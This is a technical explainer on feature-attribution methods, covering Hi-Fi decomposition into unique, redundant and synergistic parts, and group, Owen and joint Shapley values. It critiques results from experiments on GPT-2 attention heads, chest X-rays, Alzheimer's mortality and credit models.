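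The main application predicts mortality from Alzheimer's disease in 107 Italian provinces over five years, using 32 features. Ozone, PM₁₀ (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) and nitrogen dioxide were the most synergistic. Mortality from circulatory disease had the greatest total predictive power, but most of it was redundant with other features. The density of urban green areas had a correlation of only −0.07 with Alzheimer's mortality but was synergistic with pollution. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues suggest that green areas may modify the effects of pollutants. The analysis cannot support this because it uses linear regression, in which a pollutant's effect is the same however much green space there is.

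### Masking features instead of retraining

Hi-Fi trains a new model for each context. Stochastic Hi-Fi, the version that Aghilar and colleagues designed for auditing a deployed model, leaves the model unchanged. It keeps the known features of a row, fills in the others from random background rows, and averages the resulting losses:

L(S) = average loss of f(features in S from the row, all others from the background)

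The gain of feature i in context C is L(C) − L(C with i), and the unique, redundant and synergistic parts follow from it as before. Suppose the data contain two copies of a column and the model uses only one. Hi-Fi classifies both copies as completely redundant, whereas Stochastic Hi-Fi assigns all the importance to the copy the model uses and counts it as unique.

The random background values add to the error, so the numbers are not shares of explained variance. If a model outputs x₁ exactly and x₁ has a variance of 1, replacing a random background value with the true x₁ lowers the average squared error by 2. SAGE avoids this by averaging the predictions before calculating the loss. Aghilar and colleagues average the losses instead so that they can update the estimates one sample at a time.

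The estimator stores a running mean and variance for each coalition it has sampled. It mostly picks coalitions it has sampled rarely, but picks 20% at random so that it can reach any coalition. To compare two features, it evaluates a context with neither feature, each one alone, and both, using the same background rows so that shared noise cancels. This works if the losses of coalitions that differ by one feature are sufficiently similar. Sharing rows reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 3.58 on a synthetic dataset with eight features, but increased it slightly for the parity of three bits.

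The error guarantees assume independent background samples, losses within a known range, and an estimate for every relevant coalition. For ten features and losses between 0 and 1, the worst-case formula requires about 53,000 background samples for each of the 1,024 coalitions to estimate every loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The redundant and synergistic parts are then accurate only to within 0.04.

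### Results for synthetic data, GPT-2 and chest X-rays

The eight-feature dataset contains a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and one feature with a unique effect. Over five runs, the estimates had the following average correlations with these roles:

| Part | Correlation with the true role |
|---|---|
| unique, per feature | 0.98 |
| synergistic, per feature | 0.85 |
| synergistic, per pair | 0.91 |
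| redundant, per feature | 0.19 |
| redundant, per pair | 0.26 |

The method therefore largely failed to identify redundancy, one of the three parts it is supposed to separate. This may be because two columns can carry the same information without the trained network using them interchangeably.

Aghilar and colleagues also emphasise that their scores on three-bit parity were up to 411 times as large as ordinary pair scores. This ratio is a poor measure of success. Some pair indices assign the effect to the triple and correctly give each pair zero, so the ratio grows as these indices become more accurate. For the Shapley interaction index, the expected scores are ¼ or −¼, compared with a synergy of ½, so a ratio of 411 for this index probably means that positive and negative scores cancelled in the average.

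For GPT-2, the features were ten attention heads. The model had to complete sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere and John gives something to someone, so the correct answer was "Mary". For every coalition of heads, the researchers replaced the output of each absent head with its average and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct name, using five sets of prompts.

Restoring head 10.0 on its own lowered the preference for the correct name by 0.235, but restoring it in the best context raised that preference by 0.783. Testing heads one at a time would miss this contribution. The strongest average synergy was between an induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text, and heads that suppress the repeated name (synergy 0.383, redundancy 0.003). The induction head was redundant with a head that detects repeated words (redundancy 0.226, no synergy).

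Aghilar and colleagues also predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and report that they were. But their figures show more synergy than redundancy. Synergy averaged 0.272 and redundancy 0.165 for heads that copy the correct name, compared with 0.200 and 0.039 for heads that suppress the repeated one. When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy in both groups.

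The chest X-ray test used 880 images on which boxes mark the signs of disease. Stochastic Hi-Fi divided each image into 196 patches, and the comparison included three methods based on the network's gradients:

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Highest score falls inside the box | Overlap with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.335 | 0.114 |
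| random scores | 0.309 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.315 | 0.433 | 0.145 |
| GradCAM | 0.332 | 0.268 | 0.142 |

The deletion score measures how quickly the model's output falls when the highest-scoring regions are removed first. Stochastic Hi-Fi did best on this test, which closely resembles how it calculates its scores. Aghilar and colleagues stress the improvement over GradCAM, but GradCAM did worse than random scores here. Vanilla Gradient was much better at finding the marked area.

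### How stable the extremes are

The smallest and largest gains are harder to estimate than the average. With 196 patches and 1,000 sampling steps per image, Stochastic Hi-Fi samples only a tiny fraction of the contexts. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that it overestimates the unique part if it misses the context with the smallest gain. By the same reasoning, it underestimates synergy if it misses the context with the largest gain.

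Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a feature is useless, but its estimated gains in 512 contexts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The smallest estimate will typically be about −0.03 and the largest about 0.03, so the feature will seem to have redundant and synergistic parts of 0.03 each. Averaging over the contexts would mostly cancel these errors.

The largest and smallest gains also tend to move apart when there are more features to form contexts. In the analysis of 26 heads, the largest gain rose for all ten original heads and the smallest gain fell for nine of them. The synergistic part of one head, 9.9, rose from 0.586 to 2.560.

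The background distribution can change the classification entirely. In the first fever-and-cough model, the correct score for a patient with both symptoms is 80. If all the background patients are healthy, learning about the fever reduces the error only when the cough is already known, so the fever's contribution is purely synergistic. If they all have a cough but no fever, learning about the fever corrects the prediction whether or not the cough is known, so its contribution is purely unique. Even switching between two plausible backgrounds on the eight-feature dataset changed the redundant part by an average of 0.18 and the synergistic part by 0.19. Aghilar and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of background and reporting results for several.

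Even with exact gains, Hi-Fi can miss a redundant column. Suppose the target is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and x₃ is a copy of x₁. Alone, x₁ has no predictive power. It determines the target once x₂ is known, but adds nothing if x₃ is known too. Hi-Fi therefore scores x₁ as purely synergistic, although we could delete it and use x₃ instead. The redundant part covers only overlap in what a feature contributes alone, and here the overlap is between two synergistic pairs, x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₂. Williams and Beer's full decomposition has a separate part for this case, but Hi-Fi loses it by reducing 18 parts to three per feature.

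## Explaining groups of features instead of single ones

Hi-Fi did not detect the copy in the last example because it scored x₁ and x₃ separately. If we treat the two columns as one unit, the score correctly shows that the unit is useless alone, determines the target together with x₂, and has no substitute. Many questions about a model are about groups of features. A doctor may want to know how much a prediction depends on the blood lipids as a whole, and a bank may ask the same about a dozen columns derived from an applicant's payment history.

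### Two ways to score a group

The simplest score for a group is the sum of its members' SHAP values. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) calls such explanations trivial, because the calculation takes no account of the groups.

The alternative is to let whole groups play the game. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, sort the features into groups that do not overlap and give each group G its Shapley value:

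φ_G = Σ ( t! (g − t − 1)! / g! ) × ( v(T with G) − v(T) )

Here g is the number of groups, the sum runs over all sets T of other groups, and t is the number of groups in T. All the features in a group become known at once. With 50 features in five groups, the calculation needs 32 coalition values instead of about 10¹⁵.

A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its features' SHAP values. Suppose LDL, HDL and smoking together contribute 60 points to a patient's risk score, but only when all three are known. Each feature has a SHAP value of 20, so the two lipids total 40. If the lipids are treated as one player and smoking as another, neither contributes anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 30.

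Both answers split the 60 points equally, one among columns and the other among groups. But the sum depends on how many columns describe the lipids. If the 60 points also required triglycerides, each of the four columns would get 15 and the lipids would add up to 45, while their group value would still be 30.

The scores agree if splitting each joint contribution equally among the features involved gives a group the same share as splitting it equally among the groups involved. Suppose smoking and exercise form a second group, "habits", and age is on its own:

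| Features that contribute jointly | Lipids' share, adding SHAP values | Lipids' share, as one player |
|---|---|---|
| LDL, HDL | all | all |
| LDL, smoking | ½ | ½ |
| LDL, smoking, age | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| LDL, HDL, smoking | ⅔ | ½ |
| LDL, HDL, smoking, exercise | ½ | ½ |

The shares differ only when a contribution involves several groups and includes more features from some of them than from others. Such a contribution involves at least three features, so pairwise interactions never cause a difference.

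Jullum and colleagues prove that the scores agree when the model is a sum of one function per group and the groups are independent of each other. With the marginal value function, the first condition is enough. They also compared the scores in simulations with ten normally distributed features and the conditional value function. In a linear model, the difference between the scores grew with the correlation between features. Adding products of features from different groups made no difference, as expected from the table.

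A nonlinear model with interactions between groups gave a large difference even when the features were independent. But those interactions also involved only pairs of features, so the exact scores must be equal. Jullum and colleagues estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may have caused the difference.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the gap between the two scores to measure higher-order interactions between groups. A nonzero gap shows that some joint contribution of three or more features spans more than one group, but with the conditional value function that contribution may come from dependence instead of interaction. A gap of zero doesn't rule out joint contributions across groups, because contributions like the one in the last row of the table leave no gap and others can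 cancel each other out.

### What grouping repairs

Grouping copies of a feature removes the arbitrary split of credit among them. In the earlier example with conditional SHAP, adding a copy of B lowered A's attribution from 3 to 2.67 and B's from 5 to 2.67. If B and its copy form one group, A gets 3 again and the group gets 5. With marginal SHAP, the group's total stays the same no matter how training divides the weight between the copies.

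Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) show in *Why Groups Matter* that group values also stay the same when a table records the same facts differently. In their credit model, one column counts payments less than three months overdue, and another counts payments more than three months overdue. A lender could instead record the total number of overdue payments and the number more than three months overdue. With coefficients adjusted to match, the model makes the same predictions from either version.

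Take an applicant with no short delays, 40 long ones and a value of 20 for a third feature. Absent features are set to zero, which gives a predicted risk of almost 0. Either the long delays or the third feature is enough to raise the risk to almost 1. In the second version of the table, the total number of delays is enough as well:

| Columns for overdue payments | SHAP values of the two columns | Their sum | Value as a group | SHAP value of the third feature |
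|---|---|---|---|---|
| short delays, long delays | 0 and ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| all delays, long delays | ⅓ and ⅓ | ⅔ | ½ | ⅓ |

Without grouping, a change in bookkeeping lowers the third feature's share from ½ to ⅓. With grouping, it stays at ½.

Groups can also prevent some of the impossible rows that marginal SHAP creates. If sex and pregnancy are in the same group, the calculation always takes both values from the same person, so it never creates a row for a pregnant man. If the groups are fully independent of each other, the marginal and conditional value functions give the same group values, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them.

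### Owen values

A group value says nothing about the individual members. The Owen value, named after the Guillermo Owen who also proposed the pairwise interaction index, divides the credit first among the groups and then within each group. We can again picture features arriving in random order, except that once one member of a group has arrived, the rest of the group must follow before anyone else. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, give the formula for feature i in a group of m features:

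Owen value of i = Σ Σ ( t! (g − t − 1)! / g! ) × ( k! (m − k − 1)! / m! ) × ( v(T and K with i) − v(T and K) )

The first sum runs over sets T of other groups, and the second runs over sets K of other members of i's own group, where k is the number of features in K. The members' Owen values add up to the group's Shapley value. If every feature is its own group, the Owen values are ordinary Shapley values.

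In the 60-point example, smoking gets 30 points and each lipid gets 15, so the grouping alone makes smoking look twice as important as LDL. Because all three features play the same role in the game, this split breaks the symmetry axiom, as Naudot and colleagues prove for Owen values in general.

In the example with copies, A keeps its value of 3, but B and its copy get 2.5 each, so a chart of individual Owen values would still rank A above B. Readers can see that B's group outranks A only if the chart also shows the group's total of 5. Dividing a group's credit among its features also brings back the unrealistic rows, because the formula needs coalitions in which only part of feature i's group is known.

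The same idea works for groups within groups. The SHAP software can follow a nested hierarchy, for example with latitude and longitude inside "location" and location inside "area". SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* uses eight features of Californian housing districts and confirms that a hierarchy without any groups reproduces the ordinary SHAP values. For 99 rows, the exact calculation took 10.06 seconds, a ready-made hierarchy of pairs took 2.14 seconds, and the special algorithm for trees took 0.35 seconds. The speed of hierarchies is therefore mainly useful for models that are not based on trees. *ShapBPT* (2026) applies nested Owen values to images, using a hierarchy of regions built from the image data.

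### Joint Shapley values

Group and Owen values require every feature to belong to exactly one group. An analyst who wants to compare LDL and HDL with LDL and smoking needs overlapping sets. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, score every set of up to k features. Features again arrive in random order, but several can arrive at once: at each step, every set of up to k of the remaining features is equally likely to come next. The joint Shapley value of a set T is

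φ_T = Σ qₛ × ( v(S with T) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S of s features outside T, and qₛ is the probability that exactly S has arrived and T comes next. If T does not arrive as a set, it contributes nothing. The values of all the sets add up to the worth of the full coalition.

When the 60 points are divided among sets of at most two features, each single feature gets 16.7 and each pair gets 3.3. The pair of lipids gets so little because it contributes the 60 points only when both lipids are added together after smoking, which has a probability of 1/18. A joint value therefore depends on how often a set is added as well as what it contributes, and it is not comparable with the group value of 30.

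The values also shrink as k grows, because more sets share the same total. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the mean absolute value for the share of lower-status residents was 2.47 at k = 1, 0.63 at k = 2 and 0.42 at k = 3. At k = 2, the pair of this feature and the number of rooms ranked third among all features and pairs, but its Shapley-Taylor interaction ranked only 16th. This is possible because a pair can matter a great deal without interacting much.

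A simulation by Harris and colleagues shows that single-feature scores can also fail to distinguish a model whose output never changes from one whose output does. The second feature was always one minus the first, so the model x₁ + x₂ was constant, while x₁ − x₂ varied. Each feature had a mean absolute score of 0.122 in both models, but the pair's was 0 for the sum and 0.098 for the difference.

Ordinary SHAP values can show the same contrast if we add them within each row before taking absolute values. In the earlier model x₁ + x₂, where each column was 1 or −1, the mean absolute SHAP value of the pair is 2 when the columns are always equal, 1 when they are independent and 0 when they are always opposite. Adding up the bars of a standard importance chart gives 2 in all three cases.

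### Removing or shuffling a whole group

To find out how much a group matters for accuracy, we can measure the error with and without it. Au and colleagues define four such scores, two for the existing model and two that require training new ones:

- **Shuffling the group:** the rise in error when the group's columns take their values from other rows, with all the columns shuffled together so that they still fit each other.
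- **Keeping only the group:** the error with all columns shuffled, minus the error with every column outside the group shuffled.
- **Leaving the group out:** the rise in error when a new model trains without the group. This is LOCO for groups.
- **Training on the group alone:** the error of a constant prediction, minus the error of a model that has only this group.

They also compute a grouped Shapley importance, using the second score as the value function.

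One experiment compares all five on 1,000 rows and three groups of ten features. The features in group 1 are noisy versions of a hidden variable U, and group 2 is a near-copy of group 1. Group 3 measures an independent hidden variable V. The target is 2U + V plus a little noise, and the model is a support vector machine. The scores, in units of squared error, were:

| Group | Shuffling it | Keeping only it | Grouped Shapley | Training on it alone | Leaving it out |
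|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 6.04 | 4.12 | 3.93 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 5.90 | 4.01 | 3.93 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.54 | 0.58 | 1.01 |

Group 3 is the only group whose removal would make a newly trained model worse, because groups 1 and 2 can replace each other. Yet it appears least important in the first four columns. The retraining scores mostly fit the target's formula, in which U contributes a variance of 4 and V a variance of 1. The exception is the 0.58 for group 3 alone, but its standard deviation across the test splits was 1.01.

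Au and colleagues also built models by adding one group of features at a time, always choosing the group that reduced the error most. Over 100 random samples of the data, the procedure began with group 1 in 46 cases and group 2 in 54. It then always added group 3, which reduced the error from 1.2 to 0.2. It added the remaining group in only 15 cases, although the threshold for adding a group was very low.

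So grouping solves the problem of near-copies only if the near-copies are in the same group. If groups 1 and 2 were merged, leaving out the merged group would reduce performance by about 4, because the new model would have no information about U.

A second experiment tests what happens when groups differ in how strongly their members are correlated. Three groups affected the target through the same formula, but in a random forest the least correlated group was on average less than half as important as the most correlated one. Au and colleagues attribute this to the forest, which tended to split first on the highly correlated features whether or not they influenced the target. But the groups' true importance also differed, because the formula includes −4x₅ − 6x₇, which has a variance of 52 if the two features are independent and 100 if they are identical. So the experiment cannot show how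 much of the gap is due to bias.

### Where the groups come from

Jullum and colleagues describe two ways to group features. The first is by meaning. In their example, a random forest predicts car insurance claims from 23 features, which they divide into personal information, track record and car information. The second is to cluster features that depend strongly on each other. They see no single correct grouping and suggest trying several.

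Correlation does not always identify features that share relevant information, as in the earlier example of two-digit numbers with the same first digit. The SHAP software therefore offers a clustering that takes the target into account. According to SHAP's *bar plot* page, the procedure is:

1. Train XGBoost models to predict the target for each pair of features, which means 190 pairs for 20 features.
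2. Compare the models' losses to give each pair a distance, from about 0 if either feature would do equally well to about 1 if their information about the target is independent.
3. Repeatedly merge the closest features or clusters into a tree.

By default, SHAP measures the distance between clusters by their closest members. FACET's dendrogram uses the same rule and has the same risk of long chains. If the analyst supplies no target, SHAP uses a distance between the columns themselves.

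The importance chart brackets features whose distance is below 0.5. In the census income data, only marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) are this close. The brackets do not change the SHAP values. To change those, the analyst has to pass the tree to an explainer that follows it to compute nested Owen values.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, apply the clustering to simulated data on subscription renewals. Advertising spending has no effect on renewal, but it is one of the model's three most important features. It depends on how much a customer uses the product and how recently the product was upgraded, both of which affect renewal. The clustering shows that spending is highly redundant with both. Grouping spending with these two features would credit the information they share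 without singling out advertising, but it would not show which of the three the company should change.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) groups features using the model's function instead of the data, by splitting the function into parts that do not interact. Fever and cough in the first toy model would form one group, even though they are independent. Two near-copies in an additive model would stay separate, so this grouping does not fix the way credit is split between copies. If interactions link all the features, directly or through other features, they form a single group and the explanation does not distinguish between them.

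### How the choice changes the answer

The 60 points that require LDL, HDL and smoking give different results under each grouping:

| Groups | LDL | HDL | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| LDL and HDL | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| HDL and smoking | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The values in the last two rows are Owen values. Smoking can account for anything from a quarter to half of the points, although the model and the patient are the same. Naudot and colleagues stress that each grouping defines a different game, so nobody should compare scores across groupings. Someone could make a sensitive feature look less important by grouping it with the features it interacts with. An auditor should therefore fix the groups before seeing the results, or report several groupings.

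Large groups also tend to score higher. Some researchers correct for this by dividing a group's importance by its number of features, which can be misleading. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, a group of six features contained two useful ones and a group of two contained one. The three useful features were equally strong. The larger group was about twice as important, but dividing by size would rank it below the smaller one because its four useless features would lower its average.

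### Inside and between groups

A high group value can mean that the members are strong individually or that they work together. At the input (1, 1, 1), the group of x₂ and x₃ has a value of 2 for both functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, although the two features interact only in the second. In the insurance example, personal information raised the predicted risk most for a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work. Jullum and colleagues point to the distance and to two children who drive, which is plausible, but the group contains many other features, and we cannot tell from its value which of them mattered.

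Group values also do not show whether groups interact. The lipids and smoking would each get the same 30 points if each contributed 30 on its own. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) therefore separates a group's joint effect, which measures its influence, from interaction effects, which measure synergy and redundancy.

Applying the second-order difference to whole groups instead of single features gives the missing term. For the lipids and smoking, the difference is 60. It would be 0 if each contributed 30 on its own. DIP's interaction surplus is a similar measure for predictive power. With five groups, the 32 coalition values already computed for the group values also give exact interaction scores for all ten pairs of groups and for larger combinations. An analyst still could not tell from the score for lipids and smoking whether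 smoking interacts with LDL, HDL or both without splitting the lipid group again.
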